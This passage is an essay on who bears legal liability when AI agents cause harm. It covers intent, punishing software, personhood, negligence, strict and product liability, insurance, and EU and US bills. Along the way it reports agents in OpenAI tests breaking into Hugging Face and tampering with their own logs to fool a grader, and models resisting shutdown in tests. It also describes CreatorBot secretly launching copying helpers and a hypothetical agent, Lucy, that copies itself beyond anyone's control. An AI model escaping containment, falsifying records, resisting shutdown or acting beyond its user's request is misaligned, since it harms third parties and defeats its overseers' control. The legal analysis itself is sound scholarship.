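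The first result is weak evidence of anything like intention. A program told to build a server, with nothing else to do, may well stick to that task. The made-up budget limits are more useful, because a company can learn from them what to expect if it uses such software to bargain. A manager who has read about the experiment and deploys a similar AI agent without restrictions would find it harder to argue, if charged under England's Fraud Act, that he never thought it might make false claims. The prosecution would still have to prove that he was dishonest.

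This is roughly how Gervais and Nay want criminal courts to use their findings. Courts would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy the software, rather than find the software itself guilty. Gervais and Nay also suggest new offences of endangering people by releasing poorly controlled systems.

But Gervais and Nay's fourth and fifth factors are hard to reconcile with the word "intent". People don't normally think an act is more deliberate because it is hard to explain or because it took place in a hospital. Those are reasons to make someone pay for the harm. Gervais and Nay can answer that allocating responsibility is the whole purpose of legal intent, but a jury that heard a judge say the software "intended" a death might take the word in its ordinary sense.

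### A worked example

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) treat an AI system's design as evidence about the people who made it, rather than considering the software's own intentions. The goals the system is built to pursue are evidence of its makers' purpose, its ability to predict results is evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

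In their main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. Without telling him, it launches several helper programs, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners cannot sue software. The user never asked for any copying, and the developer says it merely sells a general tool. Mukherjee and Chang would proceed as follows:

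1. **Draw a map.** It shows the developer, the user, CreatorBot and the ScraperBots. Arrows run from the developer to CreatorBot for the design, from the user to CreatorBot for the request, and from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots for the launch.
2. **Look at the goal.** Suppose the developer's files show that it trained CreatorBot to collect as much data as possible, as fast as possible, and ranked legal checks below that. This suggests recklessness.
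3. **Look at the predictions.** Suppose the company's own tests found that copying protected material was the quickest route to the goal, and CreatorBot's log recorded a high probability of infringement before it went ahead. The developer can hardly call the copying unforeseeable.
4. **Look at the safeguards.** Suppose the only one was a list of known pirate sites, although a better filter was available, and CreatorBot could launch helpers without asking the user. This is evidence of carelessness.
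5. **Weigh each arrow.** The developer's arrow is heavy. The user's is light if he only wanted a report, but heavy if he told CreatorBot to get past the access restrictions on a competitor's site.

The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots only shows how the developer's and the user's choices led to the copying, so it adds no blame of its own. The developer is the obvious defendant when the user is innocent. If the user is guilty, both may be liable, unless a court decides that the user's instructions outweigh the developer's earlier carelessness.

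The map would help a jury follow a complicated case and make it difficult for the developer to hide behind the software's independence. But the case against the developer depends mostly on the imaginary files. Any competent lawyer who found a log predicting infringement would have a strong negligence claim without the map. The method also does not calculate the weights, which Mukherjee and Chang leave to whoever decides the facts.

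The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. OpenAI's tests had a dangerous but legitimate goal, the earlier alerts made an escape foreseeable, and restarting the tests suggests a lack of care, so the arrow from OpenAI to its AI agents would be fairly heavy. That would support a negligence claim, but it would not prove the knowledge that section 502 requires. Mukherjee and Chang compare a system's warnings to a drug company's clinical data. The comparison is fair if employees read the logs. If nobody did, the logs are evidence only of what the company should have known.

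### Punishing the software

In 2010, the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy made the best-known case for punishing AI. He argued that a crime consists of prohibited conduct and a state of mind, so anything that supplies both can be guilty. On his account, software has knowledge if it takes in facts and analyses them, and it can have an intention if it pursues a goal. He also adapted the usual penalties, so that a court could delete a system in place of the death penalty, switch it off for a fixed time in place of imprisonment, or put it to useful work as community service.

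Hallevy sets the standard for a guilty mind too low. Even a smoke alarm takes in facts and responds to them, and people who meet his conditions may still be exempt from criminal liability because they are insane or too young. His penalties are also flawed. Prison punishes people because they want to be elsewhere, but as far as anyone can tell, switching a program off for five years doesn't deprive it of anything. Gervais and Nay reject his proposal because AI systems cannot be deterred or shamed, and any financial loss falls on their developers or users.

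The threat of deletion might deter a model from causing harm, since models have acted to avoid being shut down in some tests. But if a developer can retrain the model, a court does not need to threaten it.

It is also unclear whom the court would punish. Deleting the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face would achieve little if OpenAI kept the model they ran on, and deleting the model would also remove copies that were doing harmless work in July.

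Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the idea more sympathetically in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They considered cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person, and no person behind it is guilty. They thought any of three approaches could give lawmakers a coherent theory for punishing the system. Lawmakers could attribute to it the state of mind of people connected with it, as they do for companies. They could create offences that require no state of mind. Or they could define a state of mind for software, so that a result would count as the system's purpose if the system kept adjusting its behaviour to make that result more likely.

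Abbott and Sarch also saw possible benefits in punishing AI. Destroying an expensive system might make developers more careful, and a conviction would show victims that what happened to them was wrong. They still rejected the idea because it would require radical changes to the law, and treating software as a criminal might encourage people to think it deserved rights. They preferred modest changes to the offences that people can commit, combined with wider civil liability. One option was to require that a person responsible for a system be named in advance.

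More recent proposals tend to reach about the same conclusion. In *ChatGPT in the Dock*, Faqir (2025) raises the possibility of a new legal category, the "artificial actor", but much of his argument is for stricter duties on developers and operators.

A Swiss art project illustrates why software is rarely the best suspect. In 2014 two artists wrote Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent up to $100 in bitcoin each week on a randomly chosen item from an illegal online market. The purchases, which included ecstasy pills, went on display in a gallery in St Gallen. Police seized the whole work in January 2015, and headlines described a robot under arrest. The police later returned everything except the drugs, and prosecutors brought no charges, partly because the exhibition had raised questions of public interest. If anyone had needed punishing, the artists would have been the obvious choice,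 because they had sent the program to shop in a market full of drugs.

### Companies, rivers and software

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties of its own, such as owning property or being sued. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017. If AI systems were legal persons, a victim could sue the system itself.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given a careful account of why a company might deserve to be treated as more than a collection of people. Suppose three directors have agreed to stop a series of AI tests if the risk is serious and the safeguards have failed.

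| Director | Is the risk serious? | Have the safeguards failed? | Stop the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board follows the majority's answers to the first two questions, it has to stop the tests, although two of its three members think it should not. To be consistent, a board must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. They think such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the reasons for and against, and controls what it does.

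List has since compared AI systems with group agents. An advanced AI agent could plausibly meet the first and last conditions, but the second is more doubtful. Some of OpenAI's AI agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was unethical, which looks like recognising a moral reason. But a model can produce such text because it has learnt how people write about hacking, and the text may not reveal why the system acted.

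Lawmakers create legal persons when it is useful. The river did not have to meet any of the three conditions, and a system that met all of them would not automatically be a suitable legal person. The practical question is what would happen when a system with legal personhood caused harm.

In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan distinguishes AI agents from companies and other nonhuman legal persons. She writes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without them, and sometimes nobody can find a responsible human. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, if MJ Rathbun had been a legal person, Shambaugh would have had a defendant, but one without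 an address or money.

The more serious objection is that personhood would protect the people behind the system. A company's owners normally lose only what they have invested in it. A developer could similarly put each of its riskiest systems into a separate legal person with hardly any assets, and direct victims to sue that entity instead. Some supporters of personhood would therefore require AI systems to be insured. Courts can also ignore the separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it, but they do not do this reliably. A study of American cases, cited by Mukherjee and Chang, found that courts made the shareholders of closely held companies liable about 40% of the time.

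Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay the customer. The argument might have been more credible if the chatbot had been a legal person.

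Lawmakers can also choose something in between by giving AI systems some legal rights and duties but not others. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), whose authors included a serving judge of California's Supreme Court, did not rule out treating a sufficiently distinctive AI system like a corporation or a dangerous animal. Its main example was a digital companion that overhears its owner complaining about a colleague and attacks the colleague online with damaging lies, similar to what happened to Shambaugh five years later. It also listed insurance and the ordinary liability of owners and makers as options. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that bind human beings, which does not require giving the software any rights.

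Roman law let a slave trade with a fund that belonged to his master. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. The comparison with AI is limited, because slaves were human beings whom the law wrongly treated as property. But it does show that lawmakers can set aside money for victims without making a machine a legal person.

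### Which states have barred AI personhood?

At least three American states have barred AI personhood by statute:

- **Idaho (2022)** says that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood.
- **North Dakota (2023)** excludes the same things from its general legal definition of a person.
- **Utah (2024)** forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI. Its list also covers plants, land, bodies of water, astronomical objects and the weather.

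As the lists suggest, these laws were partly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. A 2025 Ohio bill was more directly about AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, stop them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and make clear that people are responsible for harm.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and the EU's Economic and Social Committee warned that it would make developers less careful.

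Under a state ban, courts can still use any of the methods for holding the people behind the software responsible. The ban also may not stop software from running a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that under some American statutes a founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave. The company would be the legal person, and the program would control it. Gervais and Nay accept that this is possible in several states. Lawmakers worried about people using AI to shield themselves from liability should probably pay more attention to companies with no people left in them than to legal personhood for AI.

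### Whom do people blame?

Danaher predicted that people would want to punish machines, and there is some evidence that they do. In an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), 40 students each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly told them they had found too few objects in a game to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than a vending machine. The experiment was small, and the robot did not make the mistake itself, because researchers were controlling it from out of sight.

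Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge a decision about a missile strike that might kill a child but might also prevent a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. About 72% of those who read about the AI were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51% for the drone. The others objected that a machine was not a proper target for such judgements. Both machines faced the same choice, so the difference suggests that people's willingness to judge a machine morally depends partly on how researchers describe it.

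The most relevant study for lawyers is *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* by Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021). In two surveys with a total of 3,559 participants, people assigned some punishment to AI systems and robots that had caused harm, even though they did not think the machines had the mental states that would justify it. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved, and were unwilling to let the machines own assets they could use to pay a fine.

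Lawmakers have some reason to consider these attitudes, because people may lose respect for the law if courts regularly tell angry victims that nobody did anything wrong. But Lima and colleagues' participants wanted a punishment that they expected to achieve nothing. No court could satisfy that request, although Burgundy's courts may have satisfied a similar wish when they hanged the sow.

Popular blame can also let a machine's makers off too lightly. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car driven jointly by a human and an automated system killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore fail to put enough pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars, and suggested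 that legislators set safety standards instead.

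## Which liability rules would leave someone to answer for the harm?

Without writing detailed safety standards, legislators can give companies a financial reason to prevent harm by making them pay for the harm their software causes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that lawsuits under existing laws are one of the main ways to get redress while Congress moves slowly. The Trump administration has also embraced liability, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that experts think American law may not cover AI agents that go rogue.

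Suppose an AI agent gets out of a laboratory's test and damages a stranger's computers. The stranger's chances depend heavily on which rule applies:

| Rule | What the victim must prove, besides harm and causation | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The laboratory took less care than it should have | It was careful, or only its own staff can see that it wasn't |
| Product liability | The software is a product and has a defect | The laboratory was still testing the software and had not supplied it to anyone |
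| A principal's liability | A legal agent of the laboratory, such as an employee, committed a wrong while working for it | Software is not a legal agent |
| Strict liability | The harm came from an activity or thing that the rule covers | The rule may not cover AI |

### What a precaution is worth

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and the best-known attempt to say how much care is reasonable came from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the fair comparison is between its burden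 and the expected harm it would prevent.

Imagine a small laboratory that tests how well AI agents can hack. If the agents escaped, they would do about $40 million of damage to other companies. The laboratory could pay staff to watch the tests at night, and could also move the tests to a separate network.

| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of an escape per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
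| None | $0 | 2% | $800,000 |
| Night watch | $300,000 | 0.5% | $200,000 |
| Night watch and separate network | $800,000 | 0.1% | $40,000 |

The night watch costs $300,000 and prevents $600,000 of expected harm, so a laboratory without one is negligent. The separate network costs another $500,000 but prevents only $160,000 more of expected harm, so the laboratory may leave it out. If the AI agents then escape despite the night watch, the victims get nothing, because the laboratory took all the care it owed them.

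Hand himself admitted two years later that courts never have the statistics to estimate the probability of harm, and judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done. The probability is even harder to estimate for AI, because the record of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

Unforeseeable behaviour is a particular problem for negligence. If no reasonable person would have noticed a risk, its probability in Hand's formula is effectively zero, and the company had no duty to guard against it. A laboratory that hacks someone while testing hacking could not rely on this defence, since the victim only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but the developer of a general research assistant might. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that one of Anthropic's AI agents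 tried to fill in visa applications for the US State Department. It left some fields blank, so nobody processed the forms. Had they caused harm, a court would have had to decide whether to describe the risk as visa applications, false statements to officials, or just trouble of some sort, and whether a careful developer should have expected it. A narrower description would improve the developer's chances.

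Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate rule if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. In the laboratory example, the negligence rule leaves strangers with an expected loss of $200,000 a year from tests that may not benefit them.

### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, the laboratory would have to pay for any escape, but it still would not buy the separate network, because spending $500,000 would save it only $160,000. It would buy the night watch, as it should under a negligence rule, and pay the victims if the AI agents escaped anyway.

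Strict liability might, however, stop the tests. Suppose they bring in $400,000 a year. Under a negligence rule, the laboratory pays for the night watch and keeps $100,000. Under strict liability, it would also pay an average of $200,000 a year in damages, and so lose $100,000. It would have to give up the tests or invent a cheaper way to contain the software. A negligence rule gives it much less reason to look for one, because hiring the night watch is enough to avoid liability.

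Under strict liability, the victim also doesn't have to argue about what the laboratory should have done. Otherwise, judges and juries may have to decipher cutting-edge research, as Porcaro (2026) points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. He wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even if everyone is careful. American courts already apply strict liability to such "ultrahazardous" activities. But Porcaro acknowledges that they traditionally look for a risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data, so most victims of hacking would need a court to extend the doctrine or a legislature to change it.

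Even strict liability does not always cover unforeseeable harm. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that the old English rule on dangerous things escaping from land made defendants liable even if they had taken care, but only if the type of damage was foreseeable. The tannery did not have to pay, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage at the time of the spills.

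A legislature could draft a clearer rule, such as the model bill for American states in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes and, like California's AB 316, would rule out the defence that the AI acted on its own. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that proving negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden" when only a few companies have access to the evidence. American courts can order a company to hand over its documents, so "impossible" is too strong, but few victims can afford the experts they would need to understand those documents.

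The bill's thresholds are very high: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither the Tumbler Ridge shooting nor the imaginary laboratory's $40 million accident would come close. Their victims would still have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

### Defective software

Product liability is called strict, but in practice it is often close to negligence. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a bottle that left the factory cracked, however good its inspections were. But in many American states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and the court then compares risks and costs much as Hand did for negligence. A language model's harmful answers usually come from how the developer built and trained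 it, so most claims will be about design.

It can also be hard to say which design was defective. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a chatbot may be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data. By then, several companies may have contributed to it. Another model bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), says that product liability developed for tangible goods and has produced inconsistent results for software. Under that bill, the developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. According to the institute's summary, courts would consider whether people could control the model, how secure it was and how thoroughly the developer had tested it.

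### When software does an employee's job

If a hospital clerk carelessly sends a patient someone else's prescription and the patient falls ill, the hospital must pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. This is the most familiar case of a principal's liability for a legal agent. The hospital's liability is strict, but the patient must still show that the clerk was careless.

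If software makes the same mistake, the hospital cannot be liable as its principal, because software cannot be negligent in law. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The patient therefore has to prove that the hospital or the software's developer was itself careless, or that the software was defective. Replacing the clerk with software may have reduced the hospital's liability without making its patients safer.

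Courts or legislators could close this gap by comparing what the software did with what a careful clerk would have done, and making the hospital pay if the software did worse. This would be less severe than full strict liability, because the hospital would not pay for a mistake that a careful clerk would also have made. The rule works best when software takes over a job that people used to do, because courts then know what reasonable care requires.

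Control is another difficulty. In American copyright law, people can be liable for someone else's copying if they profit from it and have the right and ability to supervise it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this rule fails when an AI agent launches helpers that its user cannot oversee. A company might also borrow Morrisons' argument and say that attacking an outsider was not part of the software's job. Legislators who want a principal's liability to cover AI would have to decide when to allow that defense.

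### When the defendant has no money

None of these rules helps a victim much if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose the laboratory has only $5 million. Without a night watch, it faces a 2% chance each year of losing everything, an expected cost of $100,000, while the night watch costs $300,000. Taking the risk is cheaper for the laboratory under either negligence or strict liability, and after an accident the victims would recover at most an eighth of their losses.

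The same thing happens if the laboratory is rich but hard to identify. If victims could trace only one attack in four to it, it would expect to pay $200,000 a year without the night watch, still less than the watch costs.

Compulsory insurance can help with the money. If the law required $40 million of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $800,000 a year without the night watch, but could charge $200,000 plus its own costs and profit with it. The laboratory would then save more on its premium than it spent on the staff. This works only if the insurer can check that somebody is watching and can roughly estimate the probabilities. For new AI systems, its estimate may be little better than a guess.

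Britain already uses insurance in this way for automated vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first, so the victim does not have to investigate the software. The insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible.

A large enough disaster would cause more damage than any insurance policy could cover. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested letting juries award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe, so that a developer pays for part of the risk before the disaster happens. However, a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not occur.

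### What Europe chose

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Each member state must write the rules into its own law. EU directives no longer bind England, whose statute is still based on the 1985 directive that the new one replaces.

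People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data, unless they used the data for professional purposes. If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, for instance, the family could claim the cost of recovering them.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that appear later through updates or learning within their control. But unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer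 is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence may cover some surprising behaviour by AI systems.

The directive leaves out many of the harms that people have blamed on AI. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help companies such as Wolf River Electric or Hugging Face. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, such as a pensioner's savings lost to a cloned-voice scam. It also would not apply if a model that a laboratory was still testing escaped and wiped a stranger's laptop, because the model would not have been placed on the market.

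A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims. The European Commission published it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's output. Both consumers and companies could have relied on the directive.

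The AI agents' attacks have revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses unprotected when companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has repeatedly said that the EU's AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous AI agents. They are partly talking about different things, because the Act lets the Commission demand information from developers and fine them, but the fines do not go to victims.

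### What Congress is considering

In a statement to Congress, the Institute for Law & AI said existing liability law will work well for AI in some respects. But it warned that courts can decide only the cases in front of them, so they may be slow to respond where the law leaves victims uncompensated or penalises the wrong people.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious answer so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. The rule's scope depends on whose intention counts. If only the developer's does, the rule might also cover a model that helps a criminal, since the developer did not intend that either. If the user's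 intention counts too, the rule would mainly cover models that act without being asked.

The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Her co-sponsor Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states could adopt stricter rules.

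Other proposals are narrower. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law as of December 2026.

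The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim. The contents list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* shows separate sections on harm caused by developers and by deployers, who put a developer's system to use. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent, but would stay in the case if the developer has gone bankrupt or disappeared. This would give businesses some reason to check who made their software and whether the developer could pay for an accident.

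The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards. The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws does not apply to ordinary civil claims, but Barnes & Thornburg expects objections about fairness and due process.

### Software that belongs to nobody

The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint someone in the United States to accept court papers before making a system available there. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these representatives and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would save a victim from searching abroad for a defendant, but it would do little about a free program that an anonymous user has already downloaded.

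Registering the AI agents themselves would address the problem more directly. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November 2026. It is meant to let people find out who is behind an AI agent, roughly as domain names and security certificates do for websites. The operator of MJ Rathbun might not have registered voluntarily. But if code-sharing sites had accepted contributions only from registered AI agents, the operator would have had to register the agent or keep it from contributing.

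Logs could fill some of the gaps. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Server rental companies may also have payment records. But Lopez notes that the AI agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader, so a log is much more useful if the software cannot alter it.

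Lopez is more worried about an AI agent that no longer belongs to anyone. Lopez's hypothetical agent, Lucy, could start on a teenager's laptop with an email account and a crypto wallet, so the person who launches such an agent need not be a criminal mastermind.

It then sets up a new wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system yet, but that no current technology would prevent one.

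Even then, somebody launched Lucy. A legislature could make whoever last controlled an AI agent liable for the harm it causes, as the keeper of an escaped bear is liable for the harm the bear does. In practice, it would be difficult to identify that person and to collect damages, since the person might be a teenager with little money. Lucy's own wallet might contain some money, but a court that ordered its forfeiture would still need the wallet's key.

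In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on AI developers or their insurers could pay for a similar fund for people harmed by AI. The EU's new product liability directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.

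Lopez proposes a credit system for AI, which would presumably let banks, hosts and other services check an AI agent's record and refuse to deal with it if the record was bad or missing. That might limit what an ownerless system could do without anyone having to decide whether it was conscious. But a credit record does not compensate anyone, and software that can copy itself may be able to start again under a new name.

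### Innovation, open models and misuse

Critics of strict liability say that it would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on an earlier Californian bill, replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is good but incomplete. Under strict liability, the imaginary laboratory gives up tests that earn $400,000 but cost $500,000, including expected harm. That is sensible if nobody else benefits, but if the tests also help other companies fix $1 million worth of security flaws, society is worse off overall without them. The better remedy would probably be for those companies or the government to help pay for the tests, since there is no obvious reason why the victims of an escape should subsidise them.

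Some proposals would reduce liability instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. This might encourage companies to be open about their mistakes, but unless the law also provides a compensation fund, someone injured by a properly audited system would have nobody to sue.

Kahn's article also raises the possibility that strict liability would curtail open-source AI. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch off every copy or monitor how people use it. The developer might therefore have to pay for accidents it cannot prevent. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release. The EU directive instead exempts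 free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds the software into its own product is liable for that product.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so developers have reason to take more care beforehand, while they still have control. But a hobbyist who publishes a small model could hardly afford to insure against everything strangers might do with it. The institute limits strict liability to very powerful models and very large disasters, which avoids most of that problem but excludes most victims.

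Misuse is a stronger objection. If a man uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, strict liability could make the developer pay for a murder it had tried to prevent. The institute's bill would make all developers in the chain jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. That developer could then seek a share from the others, but it would be unlikely to get much from the murderer. Kahn's article mentions another possible side effect, that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself.

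It seems reasonable to apply strict liability when software attacks someone without being told to, and negligence when a user deliberately misuses it. In the first case, the developer or operator is often the only person who could have prevented the attack, and strict liability makes them pay for the harm. In the second, the user is the main wrongdoer, but a court can ask whether the developer ignored warnings or left out an obvious safeguard. Courts would still have to decide cases in between, such as the car owner who asked for $50,000 "by any means".

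### Payment without blame

Strict liability doesn't require a finding of fault, so under such a rule OpenAI could have paid Hugging Face for the damage without any court asking why OpenAI restarted its tests. Payment alone might have satisfied Hugging Face, but perhaps not the family of someone who died, because they may also want to know whether anyone ignored a warning.

Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme that pays people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault. In return, they generally cannot sue for compensation. They can still ask a court for exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, but only if the defendant caused the injury deliberately or consciously took the risk of causing it.

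Legislators could combine strict liability for AI with penalties that depend on fault. A company could then owe compensation because its software caused harm, but face a penalty only if someone proved it was at fault. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want civil penalties for companies that break its safety requirements, and Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties.
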